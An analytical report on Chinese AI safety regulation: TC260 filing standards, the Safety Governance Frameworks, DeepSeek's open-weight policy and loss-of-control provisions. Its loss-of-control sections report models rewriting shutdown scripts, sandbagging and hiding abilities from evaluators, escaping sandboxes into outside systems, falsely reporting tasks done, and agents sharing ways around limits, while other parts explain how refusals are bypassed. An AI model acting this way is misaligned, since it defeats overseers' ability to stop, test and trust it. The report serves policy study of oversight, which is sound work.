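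Under TC260's 2024 document, TC260-003, a company can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does its own, the legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part must sign the report. The assessor marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. A company that misses a requirement can explain why another measure works equally well, or describe how it will comply later, and the overall result is then "partially met". TC260-003 has no rule on whether such a service may launch, so officials decide. The 2025 standard contains no rules on signatures or on an overall result.

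### How many bad answers can remain

A service passes the main test if at least 900 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, so a service can fail every question in one category and still pass.

A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 20 on trade secrets, the minimum for that category. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. A model that failed all 10 and got everything else right would score 99 percent, or 98 percent if all 20 happened to be in the sample. A model could fail every question in five categories of this size and still reach 90 percent, even if all 100 of those questions were in the sample.

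The larger categories make little difference. The national security category needs at least 50 questions. If it has 50, about 25 will be in the sample, and failing all of them lowers the score by 2.5 percentage points, or by 5 points if all 50 are sampled. If 5 of the 50 are about weapons, two or three will probably be in the sample, and a model that answers each with working instructions loses about a quarter of a point.

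The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. It covers only the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each. A sample of 300 from a bank of 500 will contain about 12 of the questions on a risk with only 20, and the model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions it should refuse. A model that answers all 20 of those questions and refuses the rest would pass about 95 percent of the time.

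An official who saw a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent would probably reject the filing whatever its score, but the written pass marks do not require the official to do so.

#### What a perfect score would show

A model that passes every test question could still, on rare occasions, give a harmful answer. Suppose that each test question independently has the same probability *p* of producing one. The probability of seeing none in *n* questions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this equal to 0.05, and for large *n* that value of *p* is close to 3/*n*.

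With 1,000 questions and no failures, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is therefore about 0.3 percent. If people asked a million similar questions, up to 3,000 harmful answers would be consistent with the perfect score. For a category with 10 questions in the sample, the exact bound is about 26 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need to test about three million questions without a failure.

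These bounds also assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. Someone who wants a weapon will look for a wording that works and keep trying after a refusal, so the failure rate against that person can be much higher than the bound.

A 90 percent pass mark is easier to defend for the risks TC260 mainly had in mind than for catastrophic ones. A chatbot that is sometimes rude about a region or gets a product's price wrong does limited harm each time, so the average failure rate matters, and the provider can correct the model later. But a single useful answer about a pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe.

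### The sentence about deception, self-replication and weapons

The general provisions in Chapter 4 of TC260-003 state that companies "shall pay close attention" to the long-term risks of generative AI. The same sentence tells them to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the danger of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

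This is unusual in a document that otherwise deals with keyword lists and annotators, and it shows that TC260 was considering catastrophic risk about six months before it released Framework 1.0. The word "shall" also matters, because TC260-003 uses "should" for recommendations that do not affect the overall result.

But the sentence had almost no practical force. TC260 required the safety assessment to cover chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in chapter 4. A company therefore did not have to report what it had done about self-replication or weapons, and an assessor had no test to apply. TC260-003 also did not explain what "close attention" or "caution" would involve, so a company could have satisfied the sentence by doing very little.

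GB/T 45654-2025 has no chapter of general provisions and does not include the sentence elsewhere. It does not mention self-replication, malware or weapons. It does say that services used in critical infrastructure, automatic control and similar settings need protection suited to the risk, but this did not replace the missing sentence, because TC260-003 already had a similar rule.

The standard gives no reason for the change. The drafters may have wanted requirements that an assessor could check, and the sentence contained nothing to measure. By then TC260 also had Framework 1.0, which deals with the misuse of AI for weapons and with loss of control, so the committee may have decided that long-term risks belonged there. Either way, the document that officials use to judge filings no longer covers these dangers, and companies can ignore the framework with little consequence.

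### Could regulators add dangerous-capability tests to the filing?

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, argue that the filing could become a check on catastrophic risk. They propose that it also require companies to pass dangerous-capability tests and adopt a frontier safety policy. For the tests, the regulator might use an existing set from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy would set out what a company will do if its model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. It would name several thresholds above the current model's level, so that the company plans safeguards before it needs them.

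Much of this argument is convincing, because China already has a procedure in which the state examines a model and can refuse to let it launch. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed national filing in 2025 alone, and the Cyberspace Administration of China counted another 133 in September and October 2026. Companies are used to submitting test results, and officials already receive accounts that let them use a model without its moderation layer.

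The change might not need a new law either. Officials judge filings against a recommended standard, so adding a chapter on dangerous capabilities to that standard would put real pressure on any company that wants approval. TC260 can also revise its requirements fairly quickly. It took 14 months to turn TC260-003 into a published national standard, which companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft.

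Zhang and colleagues cite the sentence on long-term risks as a precedent. They call the February 2024 document a draft, but it was the final version of TC260-003, which makes the precedent somewhat stronger. But the committee then left the sentence out of the national standard, which weakens the claim that the committee was already moving in the direction they recommend.

The numerical pass marks measure how often a model's answers are unacceptable, not what the model can do, so it goes too far to see them as evidence that regulators are willing to impose capability-based standards. To measure a capability, testers have to get past the model's refusals and find its best performance. Zhang and colleagues describe suitable methods, including multi-step tasks for agents and studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools. These methods take much more time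 and expertise than a list of questions, and the result can't be an average over 31 unrelated risks.

Running such tests on every service that files would make little sense. Many applicants will be far from the frontier, and a phone assistant does not need a biosecurity study. Regulators would first need a threshold based on computing power or capability to select the few models that need such tests.

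The tests would also depend on the companies' honesty. A company that writes its own questions and wants approval has little reason to look hard for a result that would delay its launch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the danger of opacity and underreporting when companies audit themselves, and note that thresholds are less useful against unforeseen threats. Government testers with access to the model could repeat the most important tests, and the two existing rounds of official review would be a natural place for this.

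The timing of testing is harder to fix. Companies file just before launch, which is too late for dangers that arise from internal use or from theft of the weights during development. Under the 2025 standard, companies are asked to reassess important updates themselves after launch, so a model could become considerably more capable without the standard requiring another government test.

A better standard also cannot extend the filing to models that a lab never offers to the public, because the 2023 Measures exempt them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that China could instead require the tests in a future AI law. Such a law could cover in-house models, but only if it required testing during development. The version Zhang and colleagues propose, like the filing, would require the tests before deployment.

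## How the safety frameworks treat misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

TC260 had already written about weapons and malware in Framework 1.0 when it left both out of the filing standard. Framework 1.0 and its two successors describe how AI could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and suggest countermeasures. Most of these countermeasures suit a model that a company runs on its own servers, and they largely stop working once the company publishes the model's weights.

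### Weapons

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) places weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and military uses. The concern is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The list does not include radiological weapons. The risk depends on how much closer a person gets to a weapon with the model than without it, even if each answer is lawful.

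Framework 1.0 contains three countermeasures. First, developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training data. Second, AI systems should provide only services within a preset scope and leave out functions that people might abuse. Third, the end use of AI systems should be easier to trace, to prevent people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction.

It is unclear who should do the tracing, because TC260 addresses its technical measures to developers, service providers and users together. Its ten guidelines for developers call for regular safety tests but do not mention testing for weapons knowledge.

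A summary table at the end of the framework lists the countermeasures for each risk. For weapons, it includes the service limits and tracing but not the exclusion of data, which it lists only for improper training data and data leaks. A developer who relied on the table would miss the only measure for weapons that applies before training.

Framework 2.0 also covers missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, the drafters call the danger a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Loss of control here means that knowledge governments try to restrict reaches people who should not have it, not that an AI system escapes its operators. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

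Version 2.0 also specifically mentions extremist groups and terrorists. The route to misuse it describes is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on documents it looks up while answering.

Like version 1.0, version 2.0 lists excluding sensitive data from training as a countermeasure. Sheehan and Singer discuss this measure as part of 2.0's deeper treatment of catastrophic risk, but its wording is almost the same as in 1.0. It also does little to address the drafters' worry about retrieval, because a model with retrieval can look up a document that its developer kept out of the training data.

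TC260 makes broader commitments in the first principle of Framework 3.0. It calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, which the matching principle in 1.0 does not mention. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, so those norms have yet to be written.

A day after the release, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry how it assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to the business news outlet Yicai, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China takes the risks of AI very seriously and is working to prevent its abuse, and he pointed to Framework 3.0. Guo did not say how large the ministry thought the biological risk was.

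Chinese policy researchers have discussed the subject in more detail. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a March 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has one chapter on terrorists' misuse of highly capable language models and another on whether China and the United States can curb misuse by non-state groups. The collection followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. The researchers can influence officials but cannot impose duties on developers.

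### Cyberattacks

Framework 1.0 treats AI mainly as a tool that makes human attackers faster. The uses TC260 lists are finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks and manipulating people into giving access. These uses make attacks easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

The summary table lists only one countermeasure for the use of AI in cyberattacks, a mechanism to protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs. This would not protect a hospital or bank that someone attacks with the model's help. Framework 1.0 groups purpose-built cyber weapons with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons instead, so these cyber weapons are covered by the service limits and tracing.

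By Framework 3.0, cyberattack had become a category of its own, with three parts.

The first is the spread of attack capability. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Version 1.0 described attackers using AI for separate tasks, such as writing an email or a piece of code, while version 3.0 describes AI systems that can link these tasks together, so the attacker needs to understand much less.

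The second part concerns traditional security products, which compare network activity with fixed rules and samples of known attacks. An AI system can keep changing its methods until its activity matches neither. TC260 therefore considers these products at risk of "structural" failure, which faster updates alone would not fix. It adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

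The third part describes an attack with no human attacker, in which an agent working on a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms its own intention to attack and breaks into another system. TC260 writes that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. TC260 refers to research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks, broke through the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

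Measures against malicious users cannot prevent this third kind of attack, because the user has done nothing wrong. TC260 says that weak constraints on the model, weak isolation and a lack of real-time monitoring let faulty reasoning turn into a real operation. A company can work on all three for an agent it runs itself. If someone else runs a downloaded model as an agent, isolation and monitoring are up to that person.

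Framework 3.0 has a chapter of technical countermeasures and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. State broadcaster CCTV reported that government departments are to focus on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, while companies build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described an evaluation system that combines self-assessments by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

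Much of that system still has to be built. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking, as was testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. This gap is serious because guardrails are often the only thing that keeps malicious users from misusing a model's capabilities.

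### Keeping knowledge out of a model

To exclude weapons data, a developer filters out training documents that would help someone make a weapon. If this works, the model never learns the information, so users can't extract it with clever questions or by removing the model's refusals. No other countermeasure in the frameworks has this advantage.

Deciding what to remove from the training data is difficult. A chemical weapon manual is clearly something to remove, but much of the relevant science also appears in ordinary textbooks and in research on vaccines, pesticides and reactor safety. A narrow filter leaves most of that science in, while a broad one makes the model worse at medicine and chemistry, which few companies would accept. Framework 1.0 asks developers to exclude "sensitive data" without defining it or giving a way to check the result, so two companies could follow the advice and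 produce very different models.

Filtering also cannot stop a capable model from using the general science it did learn to infer some of the missing material. Anyone who has the missing documents can give them to the model through retrieval or, if the model is open-weight, through further training. They must still find the documents and recognise which ones matter, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for a trained chemist.

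Data exclusion is much less useful against cyberattacks. The knowledge that makes a model good at finding software flaws for programmers to fix also makes it good at finding flaws to exploit, so removing it would make the model a poor programming assistant. TC260's examples of data to exclude all concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

### Refusals, access limits and monitoring

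Developers can train a model to refuse to share dangerous knowledge. Refusals are easy to add and stop most casual requests. But they depend on the model detecting what the user is trying to do, and users can hide their purpose or split a project into parts that look harmless. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that models may not properly learn safety rules in training, and that attackers can insert malicious instructions to bypass the guardrails.

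Companies add guardrails outside the model, such as a second program that checks questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. They can update these guardrails without retraining the model as soon as they learn of a new trick for evading them.

Access limits control who can use a system and for what. The advice in Framework 1.0 to keep services within a preset scope works well for a narrow product. A bank's customer service chatbot doesn't need to write network scanning tools, so the bank can switch that function off. A general-purpose assistant's scope is nearly everything, so it has no comparable limit. Its provider could reserve risky functions for customers whose identity and work it has checked, but security researchers need many of the same functions as attackers, and an approved account can be stolen.

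Monitoring can catch misuse that the other measures miss, because a provider that keeps records can notice a pattern across many conversations even if no single answer was alarming. Framework 1.0 advises providers to reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse, and to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities. But a careful user can spread the work over several companies' services so that no provider sees the whole project. Framework 1.0 also proposes that developers and providers share information about threats, which would help if companies were willing to tell their competitors about suspicious customers.

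### After the weights are public

These safeguards are weaker when a developer publishes the model's weights. The outside guardrails run on the company's servers, so they are not included in the download, and the company cannot monitor conversations or close accounts for downloaded copies. The model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who downloads it can weaken or remove them with further training.

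Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the provider's guardrails, so the loss of safety depends on how much those guardrails contributed. A test by the safety organisation Concordia AI gives one indication, though it measured behaviour other than weapons misuse. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the guardrails and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

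TC260 took two years to directly address the misuse of open-source models. Framework 1.0 only warns that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it. Framework 2.0 added that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. That might catch an accidental defect, but it would not stop a criminal who retrains a model on purpose, because the retrained model works as the criminal intends.

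In Framework 3.0, TC260 recognises the two main problems with open models: people may remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. If researchers discover a year after release that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, but everyone who saved the old one still has it.

The frameworks' other advice is of little use once a model's weights are published. Tracing end use would require knowing who has a copy, and anyone who downloads the model can decide what limits to place on its use. Excluding dangerous material from the training data remains the most effective measure, because the downloader has to supply the missing knowledge. Developers that plan to publish their weights therefore have the strongest reason to filter their data.

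### The case for open release

Chinese developers and officials know these risks and still favour open release. DeepSeek set out its reasons in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It adds that organisations can run the model on their own computers to keep control of their data. They can also build their own defences on it, so that society doesn't depend on a few closed systems that might fail.

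Officials also give a strategic reason for supporting open-source AI. In Framework 1.0, TC260 lists this support under supply chain security, next to plans to jointly develop chips, frameworks and software. The document also warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off supplies. From this point of view, open release protects China against foreign pressure, so restricting it for safety would mean giving up something the government also counts as security.

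In Framework 3.0, TC260 also criticises closed models because the company alone designs the safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them.

One objection to open release is that it cannot be undone. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, points out that nobody can contain a model after release and that others can fine-tune it to bypass its safeguards. CFG accepts that open models make research and useful tools more widely available, and it rejects a simple choice between open and closed. But open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones, so the argument that they are too weak to be dangerous becomes less convincing each year.

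DeepSeek's argument about defence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A hospital can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. Attackers can search for flaws too, but each repair leaves them one fewer to exploit. No comparable defence exists against an engineered pathogen, because vaccines and treatments take months to develop at best. Helping thousands of honest biologists also does not cancel out the harm from one person who succeeds with a weapon.

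Transparency is a good argument for giving outside experts access to a model, but it doesn't require giving everyone the weights, since a developer could let selected researchers study them under supervision. Supervised access would not give users local control of their data or protect them from being cut off by a foreign provider or government, so those are better arguments for full release.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

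DeepSeek's policy is an attempt to keep open release while withholding the most dangerous models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company assesses online services and open weights separately, so a model may be acceptable for one and not for the other. For open weights it uses three levels in each risk area:

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
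|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards, a test without guardrails and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above frontier models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red line |

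If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The test without guardrails is the most useful part of the policy because the tested model is closer to what people will download. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model proposed for open release must undergo this test in all four areas, while 程 lists it among the conditions for L2. The test does not fully measure dangerous capabilities because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

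Another weakness is that the levels compare a model with other models. This is sensible for L1, since a model adds little risk if a stronger one is already free to download. But if a competitor publishes a model that can guide a novice through part of a weapons project, every slightly weaker model then falls into L1. If companies all reason this way, they could raise the level of freely available capability step by step, with each release seeming to add little. DeepSeek plans to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so its staff could notice this happening, but the thresholds still depend on what other companies have released.

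The upper threshold also moves as the frontier advances. A model that matches today's frontier is in L3, but if other companies release better closed models next year, it drops to L2 without becoming any less capable. This makes some sense for cyberattacks, because defenders may have used the year to repair their systems, but the delay gives much less protection against biological weapons.

DeepSeek's licence terms are a weak safeguard. 程 reports that the policy relies partly on licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not forbid any particular use. Even a strict licence would not deter a terrorist, although it could influence companies that offer the model to their own customers.

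The committee that approves releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek could also change the policy, and competitors don't have to adopt one.

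### What is still only advice

The frameworks do not legally require developers to filter weapons data, test a model's attack skills or trace what people do with it. The newest material on open models creates no legal duties either. A CCTV programme republished by 华侨网 described Framework 3.0 as drawing red lines and prohibiting certain conduct when people download and use open-source models. But officials could punish someone for crossing one of these lines only if the conduct also broke a separate law.

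The binding 2023 Measures can usually be relied on for a public chatbot, but they are a poor fit for published weights and private copies, so the safety frameworks' advice matters most in those cases.

Framework 1.0 already included a proposal that could have narrowed this gap. TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and requiring them to have safety protections from design through maintenance. Such a duty could apply before a system is released, but TC260 did not specify the threshold or which authority should keep the register.

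## How the safety frameworks treat loss of control

In Framework 1.0, TC260 described loss of control in a single sentence, as something that might happen in the future. Two years later, in Framework 3.0, it cited reports of models that had resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken out of test environments. The countermeasures are often vaguer than the warnings. For example, TC260 sets out the principle that people must keep the final decision, but does not explain how a developer can show that this is the case.

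### Framework 1.0: a risk for the future

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers loss of control under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes a scenario in which AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to take control from humans.

Most of these steps would make an AI system harder to stop. A system with its own money or computing power would no longer depend on its operator's servers, and once it had copied itself, shutting down one copy would leave the others running. Self-awareness is different, because a system can resist being switched off without it. A system that pursues a task single-mindedly may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Developers can test whether a model tries to copy itself, but they have no accepted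 test for self-awareness.

The official English text is more definite than the Chinese, which leaves the possibility open without predicting it. The English text says "there is a risk" of AI doing these things, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times reports the same passage as saying that such a future "could not be ruled out".

TC260 classed the scenario as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. The English text also uses "loss of control" elsewhere, for systems such as self-driving cars that fail because of misuse or an outside attack. That is an ordinary malfunction, in which an engineer can usually still switch the car off.

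Framework 1.0 lists two technical measures against the ethical risks. The first, filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, does not address loss of control. The second is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety with "high-efficient emergency management and control measures".

A power company could partly check its compliance with the second measure by writing and rehearsing an emergency procedure. But TC260 does not specify how quickly the procedure must work or what it must be able to stop. The measure also applies only to systems in key sectors, so it would not cover a model that copied itself from a laboratory's server to a rented one before it was deployed.

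More generally, TC260 asks developers to keep improving the explainability of AI so that people can understand how a system reaches its results. This could help them notice a dangerous plan early. However, almost any improvement would satisfy this request, and TC260 acknowledges in the same document that deep learning is largely a black box.

### Framework 2.0: a sudden leap and an off switch

In Framework 2.0, the loss-of-control scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. The AI acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power only after this leap.

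A leap in capabilities would leave people little time to respond. If capabilities grow steadily, developers can test each model and add safeguards before the next one. After a leap, the latest test results would be for a much weaker system, and standards, which take months to write, would be even further out of date.

The 2025 version also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". None of the four principles in Framework 1.0 had mentioned loss of control. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and referred to a possible "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times.

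According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix to the framework, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", lists loss of control first. It calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

#### Who really makes the final decision

It is much harder for a developer to check whether a person understands the decision they are approving than to confirm that their approval is required, which is easy.

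Ma Xingjun, who studies self-improving AI systems at Fudan University, has seen this problem in practice. He said in an interview that an AI system would sometimes report that a task was finished when it had actually changed the measure of success (reported by 张, 2026, in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*). When the code is complicated and the reports are long, people can hardly review the work themselves, so they ask the AI about it without knowing whether they can trust the answer.

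A company could require a signature at every critical stage and still have little control. A better check would be to plant known errors in the AI's work and count how many the human reviewers catch. The principle that Sheehan and Singer quote does not require this or specify which stages are critical.

#### Whether the off switch works

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement, such as the number of attempts to reach outside networks, crosses a limit. A one-click control needs a person to notice the problem and press the button. The circuit breaker is faster, but it only catches the kinds of problems its designers anticipated.

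Both must be out of the AI system's reach. If an agent has permission to edit the shutdown script, pressing the button may do nothing. Neither can stop a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

The off switch is the easiest measure in Framework 2.0 to test. A developer can give the model a task, order it to stop partway through and record what happens. Concordia AI has already run a shutdown test on a DeepSeek model.

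The developer would still need to know how many failures are acceptable. If a model stops every time in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the filing's test questions. That rate may be fine for an agent that sorts invoices, but it is not obviously fine for one that manages a power grid, or for a thousand agents running at once.

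### Framework 3.0: things that have already happened

TC260 now treats loss of control as a present risk as well as a future one. Framework 3.0 lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks of AI models, alongside hallucination. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

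This change of category matters because it makes loss of control a problem for the engineers who build and test models. TC260 still lists the more distant danger, escape from human control, among what the Chinese text calls 衍生 (derivative) risks, which arise from AI's effects on society and the environment.

The English edition translates that word as "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the countermeasures, so an English reader might not realise that the two headings belong together. "Secondary" can also sound like "less important", which the Chinese word does not imply.

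#### The reported incidents

A box in the text describes three kinds of behaviour, which TC260 attributes to industry reports about "individual models" without naming any developer:

- Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script and carried on working.
- Some recognised that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
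- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

The last description fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026) reports that the agents used flaws in the sandbox (an isolated test environment) and its permission management, then obtained credentials for some of Hugging Face's internal systems and read some private data. According to Ma, the agents had worked out that downloading the answers was faster than solving the problems.

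郑 describes another case, in which agents believed to be linked to OpenAI edited a German wiki on a large scale. They used it to share answers and ways around their operating limits, and discussed how to hide what they were doing.

These models pursued ordinary goals, such as a higher test score, in ways their developers had not intended, and they did not need self-awareness or a wish for power to do so. Developers can test for each of these behaviours, which makes the 2026 account more useful to them than the 2024 scenario.

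Hidden abilities are the most serious problem for regulators because they make the tests unreliable. For example, a regulator might block any model that completes a dangerous task at least 50 percent of the time. A model that can complete it 60 percent of the time would still pass if it recognised the test and deliberately succeeded only 10 percent of the time. Repeating the test would not help, since the model would hide its ability each time.

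TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour creates new challenges for keeping AI controllable and interruptible, and for the validity of safety evaluations. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, told CCTV that testers would adjust the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology changed. That would make it harder for companies to prepare a model for particular questions, but it would not be enough if the model could still tell a test from real use.

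#### AI that improves itself

In the preface, TC260 also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building the next AI. TC260 says AI already shows signs of accelerating itself in this way, and calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

TC260 presents the acceleration as a present trend and the loss of control as an open question. American companies describe the situation in similar terms. 张 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry, while OpenAI said later that month that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened.

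Much of this work would take place inside a lab before any launch, where the 2023 Measures do not apply.

#### Shared norms and the fifth principle

Framework 3.0 calls for shared norms on catastrophic risk, but these would not necessarily be binding. The Chinese word for these norms, 准则, is also the word TC260 uses for the "principles" of trustworthy AI.

Zheng discusses what China and the United States could agree on, drawing on proposals by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. The possibilities include a hotline for urgent AI safety problems, working groups of officials, companies and researchers, and eventually a system for notifying each other of major incidents. The two countries could also share research on controlling models where the safety benefit clearly outweighs the risk of spreading capabilities. They would not share model weights, trade secrets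 or sensitive training data.

Framework 3.0 keeps the principle on preventing loss of control and gives out-of-control agents as its main example. TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Much of this is work for the state, because a developer can monitor its own models but cannot write the laws or build a national warning system.

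### The appendix on agents

The longest of the three appendices in Framework 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up about nine pages of the Chinese edition, while the technical countermeasures for all derivative risks take up about one page.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law, attributed the new emphasis to models moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen said that an agent's actions in a virtual space now affect the physical world as a result.

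The main text of the framework sorts the risks of agents into four groups, which roughly follow the way an agent works. Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop:

1. **Identity and permissions.** The shop gives the agent an account and decides what it may do. TC260 warns of stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authority. The agent might have access to the whole payment system when it only needs to issue small refunds. The shop can check this by comparing the agent's permissions with the task.
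2. **Reasoning and planning.** The agent turns its instructions into a plan. It may misunderstand them, drift away from the task or have its goal replaced by an attacker. Told to reduce complaints, it might delete them. The shop has no list to inspect here and can only try the agent out in many different situations.
3. **Tools and execution.** The agent calls other software, such as the order database. An attacker may have taken over or altered one of these tools, or the tool may return false data. The shop can limit the agent to approved tools and keep a record of every call.
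4. **Memory.** The agent stores information for later. A customer might write in an email that their refunds never need approval, and the agent might remember this as a rule. The shop can inspect the stored memories and delete false ones.

Most of these are familiar security problems involving an attacker or a careless administrator. Loss of control in the stricter sense comes mainly from planning, which is also the hardest part to check.

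If an agent cannot change its own permissions or reach the shutdown mechanism, a bad plan does less damage. A capable agent may still find a flaw in these restrictions, as the OpenAI agents did, but they give developers something concrete to build and test.

Human approval also works better if the developer requires it mainly for steps that are hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and changes to permissions. An agent may take thousands of small steps in a day, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. The guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 also state that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does autonomously.

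An earlier Chinese report on security standards for agents similarly concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter describes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

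Framework 3.0 extends this concern to groups of robots. TC260 warns that in automated warehouses, drone fleets and factories, one machine out of control can set off a chain of failures, and that groups can behave in ways no single machine would. Testing each machine separately could miss these risks.

### What a developer could check

The measures differ a good deal in how far a developer could verify its own compliance:

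| Version | Measure | What a developer could check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Whether the procedure works in a drill | How fast it must work |
| 1.0 | Better explainability | Whether explanations have improved | How much explanation is enough |
| 2.0 | Human control at critical stages | Whether a person can refuse a decision | Which stages are critical, and whether the person understands the decision |
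| 2.0 | Circuit breakers and one-click control | How often the system stops in repeated trials | The acceptable failure rate |
| 3.0 | Monitoring, warnings and emergency response | Its own monitoring and response plans | What the state will provide |
| 3.0 | Management of agents' risks | Permissions, tools and memory | Whether the agent's planning is reliable outside tests |

A regulator who wanted to make this advice mandatory could start with the off switch and the limits on permissions, because both leave evidence that an outside inspector could examine. Principles about human authority would need much more work before two inspectors would be likely to agree on whether a company had followed them.

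### How seriously China takes the risk

China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly endorsed the concern at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

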